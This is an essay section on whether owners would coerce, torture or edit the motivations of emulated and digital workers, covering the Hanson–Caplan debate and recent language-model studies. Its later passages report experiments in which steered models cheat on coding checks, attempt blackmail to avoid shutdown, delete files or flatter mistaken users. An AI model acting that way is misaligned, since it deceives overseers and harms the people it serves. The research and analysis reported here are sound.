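Experience can also mislead employers about punishment. Daniel Kahneman once told Israeli flight instructors that praise works better than punishment. One objected that cadets usually did worse after he praised them and better after he shouted at them. Kahneman realized that this would happen even if neither had any effect. An unusually bad landing is partly bad luck, so the next one is likely to be better whatever the instructor says. A supervisor who punishes people after their worst work will see the same pattern and may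 conclude that he should punish them more.

### Which findings depend on human biology

The effects of noradrenaline and dopamine on the prefrontal cortex, and the loss of nerve connections under long stress, are facts about animal brains. An accurate emulation would presumably react in much the same way, because it would copy the brain that produces these reactions. A redesigned mind might not, since its designers could give it a working memory that fear does not affect, or remove the worry that competes with the task for attention. Researchers have also tested threats on language models, but these have no stress hormones, so any effect must have another cause. We therefore can't learn much about redesigned minds or language models from the numbers in the laboratory studies, including the level of pressure at which performance peaks.

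A mind that is taught or managed with punishment has reason to hide mistakes and stick to safe methods if it wants to avoid punishment and knows more about its work than its supervisor does. This doesn't depend on hormones, and a mind that stayed perfectly calm under threat might be better at both.

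## Would emulated workers be driven by pain?

An accurate emulation would react to fear much as a person does, so economists can apply what they know about human workers to it. Hanson (2016) did this for a whole economy in *The Age of Em* ("em" is his word for an emulation). He imagines companies scanning the most productive people alive and filling most jobs with copies of them, who would work long hours for little more than the cost of their hardware. He thinks these workers need not suffer hunger, exhaustion or pain. His colleague Bryan Caplan asked why their owners wouldn't threaten them with such suffering, and the two economists argued on their blogs in June and July 2016.

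### Caplan's case for threats

Hanson argued that employers today hardly ever use physical pain, so it probably does little to motivate workers in advanced jobs. Caplan replied that free workers would quit if an employer hurt them, so the rarity of pain in ordinary workplaces is weak evidence of how well it would work on people who can't leave. Caplan later made the same objection to the motivation research Hanson relied on, which mostly concerns workers who can quit.

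Caplan expects most people to have little sympathy for emulations and to treat them worse than animals, more like characters in a video game, so the law would not protect them. Owners could also choose to copy docile people. According to Caplan, an owner's only selfish reason not to treat them as slaves would then be that he might not know how much they can do. For example, a slaveholder who threatened to execute everyone whose output fell below the 90th percentile would have to kill nine-tenths of his workers.

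An owner of emulations can find out how much a worker is able to do by making a few dozen copies of him, giving them life-or-death reasons to excel, and measuring what they achieve. He can then demand as much from every other copy, on pain of torture. The shoemaker could make ten pairs a week, but his owner was sure of only seven and paid him $1.20 for the other three. If test copies had revealed this, the owner could have demanded all ten and paid nothing.

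Caplan argues that terror works for complex tasks, citing Stalin's nuclear scientists, who feared execution if they failed and built a bomb quickly. This is weaker evidence than he suggests, because the scientists also had American designs from Soviet spies and could expect lavish rewards. Even so, their crash program took four years, while American scientists, who could quit, had taken about three. Caplan also says that Soviet and Nazi camps produced little because their main aim was to crush enemies. But managers at the Soviet camp in Norilsk badly needed output, and they offered food, shorter sentences and wages as well as making threats.

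Caplan doubts that emulations would be conscious. If they aren't, he says, his scenario is a great outcome, because humans would be fabulously rich and the emulations would feel no more pain than paper in a shredder. His economic argument requires only that emulations respond to threats as people do, whether or not they are conscious.

Hanson's first answer, in *Caplan Debate Status*, is that if scanning destroys the brain, the first people scanned must either volunteer because they expect good treatment or die against their will. This makes slavery less likely at the start, but the volunteers could be wrong about what later owners would do.

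### Hanson's oarsman

Hanson's *Oarsman Pay Parable* describes a boss on an ancient galley. If the boss can watch each rower, he can whip anyone who slackens. If he sees only the speed of the ship, he has to punish the whole crew or nobody. He could let the rowers punish one another, but they would also use that power for their own ends. If he knows only when the ship arrives, luck matters so much that a rower gains little by trying harder. Fines and bonuses would fail for the same reason. The boss could put an overseer on board, but he would then need some way to judge the overseer.

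The boss's difficulties grow when the crew have decisions to make. A captain may have to choose a route by the weather and the risk of pirates, or decide whether to wait in port for more cargo. A captain who knows more about these things than the boss does can collect an information rent.

Hanson grants that owners would know a lot about an emulation's general abilities, but he thinks most information rents in complex jobs come from the circumstances of the moment. For example, the slave shopkeeper could hide the takings of a good day. His owner could have learned everything about his talents from test copies and still not known whether the day had been good.

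Hanson adds that angry workers look for hidden ways to do damage, that miserable ones put off colleagues and customers, and that the threat of pain makes it harder to think. He believes this is why owners beat enslaved artisans and household slaves less than field slaves, and paid them more. These slaves couldn't quit, so Caplan's objection doesn't apply to this evidence. Caplan instead thinks owners felt sympathy for household slaves because they saw them every day, and rewarded artisans because they didn't know how much an artisan could produce. Dari-Mattiacci's finding that owners more often freed slaves whose work was hard to judge fits either explanation of how artisans were treated.

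The two also disagree about docility. Caplan expects owners to copy the most "robot-like" people, because owners would not have to spend resources scaring them into obedience. Hanson replies in *My Caplan Turing Test* that docility would be that valuable only if rebellions were frequent and costly, which would itself count against slavery. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, he says that both of them expect competition to select the most productive workers, and that the most productive people he knows are nothing like robots. Caplan's view also has some internal tension, because owners would seldom need to torture workers that docile.

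### Four ways to divide control

Slavery can exist without constant threats. In an Overcoming Bias post on slavery, Hanson describes four ways to divide control over a worker's pain, actions and income.

| | What the worker controls | Use of pain | Past examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full control | Very little | Frequent threats | Mines, cotton fields |
| Mixed control | Many details of the work and some income | Rare | Household service, complex jobs |
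| Debt | Job, home and whatever income is left after payments | A last resort | Slaves in Southern cities who paid their owners a fixed sum or a share |
| Ransom | Everything, once the worker or his associates have bought the rights back | A last resort if he still owes money | Slaves who bought their freedom |

Hanson concedes that full control would probably be profitable in some jobs, because an economy of emulations would be large and varied, but he expects most jobs to be too complex for it. An owner could use mixed control or debt instead, but Hanson thinks these work about as well with free people, and that enslaving people would harm their motivation.

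He also argues that slaves were usually a minority even where slavery was common, and puts their share in the American South at about 10 percent. The economic historian Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, corrects this figure to a range from at least 25 percent in Tennessee to 57 percent in South Carolina. But historical shares are a poor guide to how many emulations would be enslaved, because slaveholders had to capture people or raise them from birth, whereas the owner of one emulation could copy it as often as he liked.

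### Escape and injury

A slave could run away or kill himself, which limited how bad an owner could make the alternative to obeying. An emulation on an isolated computer could not run away. Hanson estimates that emulations could afford to save a copy of themselves every five minutes of their own time, so an owner could also restore one that had destroyed itself. Force would then cost almost nothing, and in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, cheaper force leads the employer to use more of it and demand more effort, which reduces total surplus.

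But isolation limits the work an emulation can do. A worker who deals with customers needs a connection to the outside world, and could use it to ask for help. Coercion may be easiest for someone who steals a copy of an emulation, because the thief could keep it where nobody would find it. Hanson expects most emulations to fear that someone will steal a copy of them and enslave or torture it.

An owner could also cause pain without injury. A whipped field hand might miss a day's work and lose some of his resale value, but an emulation would stay physically fit, and hurting it would take only computing time. This removes one of the main reasons employers in the earlier examples preferred pay. An accurate copy of a brain would still feel resentment and trauma, however. A reader of Hanson's post about the oarsman suggested that an emulation would use computing time remembering torture and dreading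 more of it, and that beyond some point this would outweigh any extra work. The owner could go back to a copy saved before the punishment, but that copy would have no memory of being hurt or of anything else it had learned since it was saved.

### Mind reading and test copies

If an owner could see what an emulation was thinking, he would depend less on results to judge its effort. Hanson thinks emulations could read the surface of one another's minds by putting matching parts of their brains into matching states. This would weaken his argument about information rents. The shopkeeper might no longer be able to hide his good days, and a worker planning sabotage might give himself away. But the mind reader would have to be another emulation, perhaps a copy of the same person, and the owner would have to trust it. It is also easier to see whether someone is trying hard than whether he has made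 the right decision.

Caplan's test copies would have a reason to hold back, because whatever they achieve becomes the quota for every copy. Serfs had a similar reason when lords could raise the rent. The owner could threaten to delete the slowest copies. Identical minds in identical situations might still settle on the same easy pace, so the owner would have no faster copy to compare them with. But this would be risky for them, since a copy that worked slightly harder than the others would be safe from deletion.

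Copies could also help an owner check the details of a worker's job. If he secretly gave every tenth task to two copies of the same worker, he could compare how they handled the same circumstances, and would pay about a tenth more. He would catch a shopkeeper who hid a good day's takings, unless both copies hid them. He could also test whether a worker would steal by putting it in a simulation it couldn't distinguish from reality. Hanson expects even free emulations to agree to such tests, and to be especially loyal in unusual situations because they would suspect a test. This suspicion would discourage sabotage even where the owner couldn't detect it.

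An owner could also spread the cost of punishment over many copies. A reader of Hanson's post on slavery suggested raising one emulation in a very harsh environment, copying it, and then only pretending that the copies would still be punished. Every copy would remember the earlier punishments, and none could be sure that the owner was bluffing.

Training would be less of an obstacle to coercing emulations than to coercing the workers in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, who avoid learning skills useful only to their employer. An emulation's owner could treat one trainee well until it had the skill, then copy it and threaten the copies. The owner would still have trouble getting the copies to learn anything they needed later.

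### Supervisors who are too slow

Hanson's best guess is that a typical emulation would run a thousand times faster than a human. Peter McCluskey, a blogger who commented on Caplan's post, pointed out that an owner who checked on such a worker once a day would see it about once every three years of the worker's time. McCluskey compares this to supervising sailors on the longest voyages of a few centuries ago. The fastest managers would do thousands of years of work between checks. He expects companies under close human control to lose to companies whose managers can use their own judgment.

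Owners could leave supervision to other emulations, as planters left it to overseers. Supervisors running at the same speed as the workers could watch them all day, but the owner would still have to judge the supervisors. McCluskey also thinks that emulated managers would feel for emulated workers, but Caplan notes that planters picked overseers who lacked sympathy. An owner who found one competent and heartless supervisor could copy that person for every workplace.

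He could also slow the workers down to a speed he could follow. Hanson expects the cost of running an emulation to be roughly proportional to its speed, so a thousand workers at human speed would cost about as much as one running a thousand times faster. This would suit work that can be split among many people, but faster competitors would finish first on work that has to be done in sequence.

### When wages barely cover the hardware

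Domar argued that bondage stops being profitable when free workers earn little more than subsistence, and Hanson applies this to emulations. In his talk *The Age of Em*, he said that an owner worried about revolt might as well hire emulations instead of enslaving them, since they would cost about the same either way.

The strength of this argument depends on how far wages fall. Hanson predicts that almost all wages would be within a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities, which still allows wages well above subsistence. In a 2016 Bayesian Investor review of Hanson's *The Age of Em*, McCluskey asked whether wages would be 50 percent or 1 percent above subsistence. In a reply, someone who appears to be Hanson guessed that 10 percent would be typical.

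Suppose the hardware costs $100 a day and a free emulation produces and earns $110. An owner who provides only the hardware gains $10. He loses money if guarding the worker costs more than that, or if resentment lowers output by a tenth. If free emulations produced and earned $400, an owner could lose half the output and still gain $100.

These figures cover only the saving on pay. If the owner also used threats to get a fifth more work out of the $110 worker, the owner would gain another $22. Hanson's emulations already work about 12 hours a day, so their owners would have less room to lengthen the workday than slaveholders had, but they might still force a faster pace.

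A reader of Overcoming Bias argued that slavery and torture are separate questions. If the threat of torture made emulations more productive, free ones who agreed to it would outcompete the others. If it didn't, a slaveholder would have no reason to use it and could threaten to delete them instead. Chwe's model supports the first half of the argument, since employers in it inflict pain on free people with bad alternatives. So even if low wages removed the reason to own workers, employers might still have a reason to hurt them.

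But Hanson's free emulations have an alternative that destitute humans lack. An emulation that loses its job can run at a hundredth of its old speed for about a hundredth of the cost. If it could afford that and didn't mind the world seeming to move a hundred times faster, it would have little reason to accept torture. An owned emulation would have this choice only if its owner allowed it.

### Punishment that almost never happens

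In the earlier example, hard work was as unpleasant as a pain of 4, and the employer saw only whether the work succeeded. Now suppose an owner can inspect the effort itself. A hard worker passes the inspection 999 times in 1,000, and a slacker passes once in 100. The table shows the mildest threat that would make an unpaid worker work hard.

| | Original example | Noisy job | Near-perfect observation |
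|---|---|---|---|
| Pain threatened | 10 | 40 | 4.04 |
| How often an obedient worker suffers it | 1 in 10 | 4 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Expected pain | 1 | 16 | 0.004 |
| Burden of hard work | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| **Worker's position** | **−5** | **−20** | **−4.004** |

Better observation lowers the expected pain by a factor of about 250. If a million workers were each inspected once a day, the owner would still hurt a thousand obedient workers every day. But almost all of each worker's loss is now the burden of the work itself. That burden could rise above 4, because the owner of a worker with no way out can keep demanding more until the extra output is no longer worth the computing time.

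The owner Caplan describes demands that workers reach their full potential every day, which nobody does. Suppose a worker who does his best produces 100 units on an average day, with a standard deviation of 5. The owner will punish him on half of all days if the quota is 100, but only about once in two years if it is 85.

The lower quota can still make him do his best if the punishment is severe enough. Easing off to an average of 95 would raise his daily chance of punishment from about 0.1 percent to 2.3 percent. If easing off is worth 1 to him, the threat of a pain of 47 will deter him. He would rarely be punished, but he would have to worry about it every day.

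These calculations leave out fear. The expected pain under the lower quota is about 0.06 a day. If the fear is as bad as a daily pain of 1, it harms him roughly 16 times as much as the punishments do.

How much he dreads punishment probably depends on how much control he has over it. The threat of a shock was enough to make people anxious in the experiments described earlier, but stress affected animals' brains less when they could control it. A worker who knows he can satisfy an accurate inspector may rarely think about punishment, but one who can do his best and still miss the quota has much more to fear. If emulations can feel anything, the second worker would probably suffer a great deal, even though a visitor would almost never see anyone hurt. The owner would have a reason to care only if the fear made the work worse.

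### What evidence would change their minds

Productivity figures could not settle whether emulations would be conscious. Most of the other disagreements are about facts, and researchers could study some of them now.

One open question is whether owners rewarded skilled slaves because they didn't know how able the slaves were, as Caplan thinks, or because they couldn't follow the details of the work. A slaveholder who had owned a blacksmith for twenty years knew the man's ability well. Records showing that owners cut rewards as they learned what a slave could do would support Caplan. If owners instead kept rewarding the slaves they knew best, Caplan should put less weight on test copies of emulated workers.

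Hanson should change his mind if captives did complex work as well under heavy punishment as other captives did for rewards. Criminal gangs in Myanmar and Cambodia hold people in guarded compounds, force them to run online frauds, and beat those who miss their targets. Fraud takes persuasion, and Hanson lists persuasion in *Caplan on Age of Em* among the kinds of work that need motives other than punishment. But the gangs can count the money each captive brings in, so they are more like a boss who can watch every rower. Similar practices in work whose results take years to judge would be much stronger evidence against him.

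Sympathy is harder to study in advance. Caplan cites episodes of *The Twilight Zone* in which people's attitudes change as soon as they learn someone who looks human is a machine. A reader answered with a short story in which a human feels guilty for hurting a robot that shrieks. Both examples are weak evidence of what voters would do. Better evidence would be whether people pay more for services from well-treated software, or support laws to protect it, when they believe it can suffer. If free emulations earn only slightly more than their upkeep, even a small preference for well-treated software could make slavery unprofitable.

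## Changing what digital workers want instead of coercing them

Hanson and Caplan argued about how an owner would get work out of an emulation that would rather do something else. An owner who could change what the emulation wants would not have this problem. Threats, supervision and information rents exist because the worker's aims differ from the employer's. A ship's captain who knows more than his boss about weather and pirates can use that knowledge for himself, but he would use it to choose the best route if he cared only about the boss's profit. Caplan expected owners to seek something close to this by copying docile people. Editable motivation, an owner's ability to change what a mind wants or how it feels about its work, would let them go further.

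In the earlier example, hard work was as unpleasant as a pain of 4 and raised the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.9, so the worker would work hard only if success was worth at least 10 more to it than failure. An owner could design the worker to feel that difference itself. If it enjoys success as much as a payment of 10, it will work hard without pay and end up 5 ahead on average. It will also do so if failure distresses it as much as a pain of 10, but it will end up 5 behind on average. Output and private profit are the same in both cases. The distressed worker is as badly off as the unpaid worker in Chwe's example who faced a pain of 10, even though nobody punishes it.

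### Editing once or supervising forever

An owner who relies on coercion has to supervise every worker every day, but could instead edit one mind and copy it. Suppose the edit costs $10 million to develop and lasts ten years, while supervising and punishing a worker costs $2 a day.

| Number of copies | Cost of editing, per worker per day | Cost of supervision, per worker per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2,740 | $2 |
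| 1,000 | $2.74 | $2 |
| 1,000,000 | $0.003 | $2 |

Editing is cheaper for anyone who runs more than about 1,400 copies. But the table leaves out any harm the edit does to the worker's ability. If each worker produces $110 a day and the edit lowers output by 2 percent, the owner loses $2.20 a day per copy, which makes editing more expensive than coercion at any number of copies. For a large owner, the development cost hardly matters, so the choice depends on the edit's side effects.

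A reader of Hanson's post on slavery suggested punishing one emulation and then copying it, which would be a cruel way to change what emulations want. The comparison therefore favors changing motivation once, but it doesn't show that the owner would do so kindly.

Developers of language models already change how their products react to failure, sometimes with very little effort. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave models unsolvable puzzles and repeatedly rejected their answers. Gemma, a model from Google, often produced text that read like a breakdown. After eight rounds, more than 70 percent of its conversations contained strong expressions of frustration or despair, compared with less than 1 percent for models outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families.

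The researchers then collected 280 pairs of answers to such puzzles, one frustrated and one calm, and trained Gemma to prefer the calm one. Across all their tests, the share of highly frustrated responses fell from 35 percent to 0.3 percent. The model did no worse at math or reasoning. Reassuring it in the instructions worked less well, and 10.5 percent of its responses in short conversations were still highly frustrated.

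Gemma's distress also seems to have come largely from Google's earlier work training it to be an assistant rather than a raw text predictor. Before this kind of training, Gemma and two other models, Qwen and OLMo, expressed frustration about equally often. Afterward, Gemma expressed it more often and the others less. Google had no obvious reason to want this, so a developer can apparently give a model bad reactions by accident.

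### Joyful eagerness or anxious fixation

If owners can set their workers' feelings, we can't infer those feelings from the working conditions. *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?* (Bostrom, 2014), an excerpt from the book *Superintelligence*, makes this point about emulations. A person might hate working constantly and never seeing their family, but an owner could change how an emulation felt about such a life with the digital equivalent of drugs or surgery. Owners who want the highest return would choose whatever feelings are most productive, so whether emulations would be happy depends on whether happy workers produce more.

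Human experience offers some grounds for optimism. In worldwide surveys, people rate their happiness at an average of 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4. If moderate happiness helped our ancestors function, it might help emulations too. But Bostrom points out that what suited hunter-gatherers may not suit office work in a simulation. People may also be cheerful partly because this makes them popular, in which case evolution has made us happier than we need to be to work well.

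Bostrom says we don't know which state of mind would make digital workers most productive. In most jobs it might be joyful eagerness, and emulations might work in virtual palaces without ever being ill. But joyful people may also be prone to fanciful ideas that employers don't want, and an anxious fixation on avoiding mistakes might produce more.

Stress slightly reduces working memory in people, which is a reason not to make digital workers anxious in difficult jobs, but an owner might be able to edit out that effect too. Even without such a change, an anxious mind might suit checking for errors. Different jobs could also favor different feelings, so an economy might have happy designers as well as miserable inspectors.

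Digital workers may also have no feelings to adjust. Bostrom suggests that pleasure and pain might not be the best way to motivate an advanced artificial mind, and that competition could lead to workers that aren't conscious. He thinks this could remove almost everything valuable from the future. Caplan considered a similar outcome good because he was thinking of the humans who would own the workers.

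### Willing workers who feel bad

Employers already try to change how people feel about work. In *Motivational investments and financial incentives*, Ghatak and Wahhaj (2025) model a firm that can see a worker's results but not his effort. Besides offering a bonus, the firm can invest in "inspiration," which makes effort less unpleasant, or in "guilt," which makes him feel bad when he does less than he is supposed to. Guilt is useful to the firm because the worker knows how hard he tried.

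The next table applies the idea to the earlier example. One edit makes slacking feel as bad as a pain of 4, and another removes the unpleasantness of hard work. The table leaves out the cost of the edits and assumes the employer doesn't also threaten pain.

| | Pay alone | Guilt | Inspiration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burden of hard work | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Expected pay, worker free to refuse | 9 | 4 | 0 |
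| **Free worker's position** | **5** | **0** | **0** |
| Expected pay, worker unable to refuse | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| **Captive worker's position** | **5** | **−4** | **0** |

The employer still has to pay 4 to a guilty worker who can refuse the job, or the worker would be better off staying at home. Inspiration is therefore worth 4 more to the employer than guilt. If the worker can't refuse, both edits reduce his pay to zero, so the owner has no financial reason to prefer the kinder one and will choose whichever is cheaper to install or has fewer side effects.

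This agrees with the general result in Ghatak and Wahhaj's model. A firm can use guilt in place of pay when its workers lack good alternatives, but if they have good alternatives, it has to pay them more when it uses more guilt. Better alternatives should therefore lead firms to pay higher bonuses and rely less on guilt. Ghatak and Wahhaj find that surveys of management practices broadly fit this prediction, using unemployment and workers' education and skills as rough measures of the workers' alternatives.

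The captive worker in the table never slacks, so it never feels guilty. It would look like a model employee and might sincerely say that it wanted to work. It is still worse off by 9 than an unedited worker whose owner relied on pay. As with Caplan's threats, an outsider would see no punishment, but here there would be no supervisor either.

### Whether indifferent owners would do harm

Most owners might not care whether their digital workers suffer. In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect that if people used feeling minds as tools with such indifference, the effects on the minds' welfare would be random, with no general tendency toward good or bad. Evolution may have made pain more intense than pleasure in animals, but it would not have shaped a mind that somebody designed. Even a little concern for such minds would then make their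 welfare positive on balance.

Critics of this argument point to farm animals. Farmers were mostly indifferent to how chickens felt, but breeding them for output caused chronic pain, and keeping them cheaply meant crowding and disease. Brauner and Grosse-Holz themselves say that factory farming does enormous harm, although people developed it because they wanted meat. Someone in 1921 who expected moral progress to reduce the suffering that humans cause would have failed to predict factory farming.

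The analogy shows why indifference need not have random effects. An owner who selects for output also selects for any trait correlated with it. Suppose an anxious version of a mind produces $110.50 a day and a cheerful version $110. An indifferent owner will run a million copies of the anxious one. If the cheerful version were the one that produced 50 cents more, he would run a million copies of that instead. We can't predict which he will run without knowing how feelings affect output.

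Owners might also put minds into harsher conditions than their designers planned for. If a mind still worked well enough there, its owner would have little reason to pay for a new design. Like a chicken bred for rapid growth, it might suffer because fixing the problem costs money and the owner doesn't bear the harm. Brauner and Grosse-Holz could reply that a life in such conditions might still contain more good than bad.

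Digital workers have better prospects than the chickens for two reasons. Chickens don't have to think, so a farmer loses little if they are miserable, but misery might impair difficult mental work. Changing a mind's feelings could also be much cheaper than giving every bird more space. In the example, an owner willing to give up half a percent of output would choose the cheerful version. But emulations copy brains shaped by evolution, so Brauner and Grosse-Holz's point about designed minds is less reassuring in their case.

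### Promises, threats and harsh words

Some people believe that language models give better answers if users offer them money or threaten them. *Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of promising money to 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The models did eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, including one much like the grid counting in Ferraro and Tracy's experiment. Each model tried each task 20 times with each wording of the prompt.

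| Instructions | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No mention of pay | 68.5% |
| No pay for performance | 68.1% |
| $0.50 for each correct answer | 68.6% |
| Act as a human; no pay for performance | 68.6% |
| Act as a human; $0.50 for each correct answer | 68.6% |

The offer made no difference, although the models had plenty of room to improve, solving only about a quarter of the sudoku puzzles on average. Belotti and colleagues conclude that a language model has no effort to adjust and is always doing its best. The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion, because they capped the length of the answers and, where possible, set the amount of reasoning to high. A model that could decide how long to think might respond differently. The models also never received any money and had nothing to spend it on.

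Lennart Meincke and colleagues at the Wharton School tested both tips and threats in 2025. Neither generally changed models' accuracy on difficult questions, though they sometimes made a large difference on individual questions.

Emotional language also has little effect. In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) put a sentence expressing fear, anger, happiness or another emotion before questions in math, medicine and other subjects. Accuracy usually changed only slightly in the three models they tested, though it varied more on questions about social situations. Saying "extremely angry" instead of "angry" made little difference. Gains were more reliable when they trained a program to choose the emotion for each question, but this is closer to finding wording that happens to work than to motivating a worker.

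Older models were more sensitive to encouragement and criticism. *Boosting Self-Efficacy and Performance of Large Language Models via Verbal Efficacy Stimulations* (2025) compared encouragement, provocation and criticism on three models, including GPT-3.5. On tasks of medium difficulty, criticism raised accuracy by 0.3 to 8 percentage points and encouragement by 2.5 to 6.5. One model did better with criticism, and the other two with encouragement. On easy tasks, criticism made one of the models slightly worse.

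These results give an owner of today's models no reason to threaten them. The results are weak evidence about future digital workers, because a threat in a prompt is only text and nothing happens to a model that fails. Developers who want better answers train the model instead, which edits it rather than coercing it.

### Distress and cheating

Researchers can also change a model's internal state directly, through a method called steering. They find a pattern of activity that goes with an emotion, then strengthen or weaken it while the model works. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that steering changed behavior in the expected direction in all nine small models examined.

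In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues steered Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. In one test, they asked it to write programs to pass checks that could not be passed honestly. The model could admit this or cheat, for example by writing a program that worked only on the examples in the checks. In another test, the model learned that an executive who was about to shut it down was having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. The table shows approximate rates of cheating and blackmail. The steering was stronger in the coding test.

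| | Less desperate | More desperate | Less calm | More calm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheated on coding tasks | 5% | 70% | 65% | 10% |
| Tried blackmail | 0% | 72% | 66% | 0% |

An employer who looked only at whether programs passed the checks might conclude that desperation made the model more productive. Soviet camp managers had the same problem with prisoners who reported timber they had never cut. On one coding task, the desperate model cheated without expressing any emotion, so reading its output would not have revealed its desperation.

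In a similar experiment, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, looked for a pattern that distinguished pain from fear, sadness and other bad states, and found one in all 25 models they examined. It became more active when a user mistreated the model, but not when the user described their own suffering. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) notes that repeatedly rejecting the model's work was enough to activate the pattern.

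A mid-sized model answered 69 percent of factual questions correctly when Tagliabue and colleagues strengthened the pattern, compared with 68.5 percent normally. But when the models they steered or retrained were given a choice of buttons, they pressed ones that deleted a user's photos, another model or themselves in 51 to 94 percent of trials, compared with at most 5 percent without the change. They did this even when it brought no relief, so the researchers think the state disrupted the models' usual avoidance of harm more than it made them try to escape.

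This makes it harder to say whether competition would remove distress. An owner who measured only correct answers would see no difference between the two versions and could end up with either, but an owner who had to pay for deleted files would want the calm one. Distress seems to harm what Fenoaltea called care, which employers find hardest to measure.

None of these experiments shows whether a model suffers, and a model's indifference to threats doesn't show that it feels nothing. Sofroniew and colleagues say that the states they found don't imply subjective experience, and Tagliabue and colleagues define pain by what it does and leave open whether anyone feels it. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) questions even the weaker claim that Claude has "functional emotions" by comparing its states with what emotions do in animals. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) reviews another study,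 which found that models' reports about their own states agreed moderately well with the conversations they preferred (an average correlation of 0.47 across 42 models). This suggests that the reports aren't random, but a system without feelings could also be consistent.

### When owners would still punish

Removing a bad feeling can also remove something useful. When Sofroniew and colleagues made Claude less nervous, it was more likely to attempt blackmail and expressed fewer moral doubts. Making it happier, more loving or calmer led it to agree more readily with users who were wrong. In one case, the more loving version encouraged a user who believed that their paintings predicted disasters. Workers whose owner made them cheerful might stop telling him about problems. Researchers may learn to avoid such side effects, since steering is a crude method and the Gemma edit did not measurably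 harm the model's abilities.

An edit can also hide a problem. Soligo and colleagues found that their training reduced signs of distress inside Gemma as well as in its answers. But they warn that in more capable models, removing the expression of emotion without dealing with its cause might not be enough. An owner who saw only calm answers could mistake a worker that had learned to hide its resentment for a willing one.

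Frequent changes of job can also make editing expensive. With 10,000 copies, the $10 million edit costs 27 cents per worker per day over ten years. If the work changes every month and each change needs a new edit at the same price, the cost rises to about $33, compared with $2 for supervision. An owner could avoid this by making workers want to please their employer whatever the task. But such workers might tell their employer what he wanted to hear, as the more loving version of Claude did with its users.

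Small owners may not be able to edit their emulations. Someone who has stolen a single copy, and knows nothing about how its brain works, could still threaten it. Editing a human brain in software might also remain difficult long after copying one became possible, and until then owners would have few ways to motivate emulations except those that work on people. But once someone had made a good edit, others could buy or steal copies of the edited mind.

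The argument from profit also doesn't apply to owners who want to cause suffering. Brauner and Grosse-Holz consider people who might create minds in agony out of sadism or for strategic reasons, such as to make a threat. Such a mind could suffer far more than one made to work, because its owner would be trying to produce suffering instead of output. They expect people to spend much more on creating happy minds, since more people are kind than sadistic. That prediction depends on what people will want, because better editing tools would make it easier to create either kind of mind.

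### What experts expect

In early 2025, Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people who had studied digital minds or related subjects, including philosophers, AI researchers and forecasters (*Futures with Digital Minds*, 2025). They asked respondents to suppose that someone would use machine learning to create a computer system with subjective experience by 2040, and to estimate the total welfare of all such systems ten years later. On a scale from 1 (strongly negative) to 7 (strongly positive), the 52 people who answered gave a median of 5 and a mean of 4.4. About 20 percent expected the total to be negative.

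Optimists about digital minds' welfare thought developers could design minds to be happy, that training might link success with good experiences, and that happy minds might be more productive or easier to sell. Pessimists expected developers to make minds useful and obedient but neglect their welfare. Some worried about boring work or about users who didn't believe the systems could feel anything.

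These forecasts deserve little weight as predictions. Caviola and Saad say their sample probably contains too many people who think digital minds are likely or important, and nobody has experienced the situation the respondents were asked about. The spread of answers is more informative than the average because it shows that even people who have thought about the subject disagree about whether the profit motive would lead to happy workers.

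They also disagreed about when any suffering would occur. The median estimate was that 10 percent of digital minds' total welfare, good or bad, would come before anyone put them to work. But some thought most of the suffering could occur during training, because training might involve strong punishments and require rapid change. In that case, an owner could train a mind harshly once and then run a million contented copies, and an inspector who saw only the copies at work would find nothing wrong.
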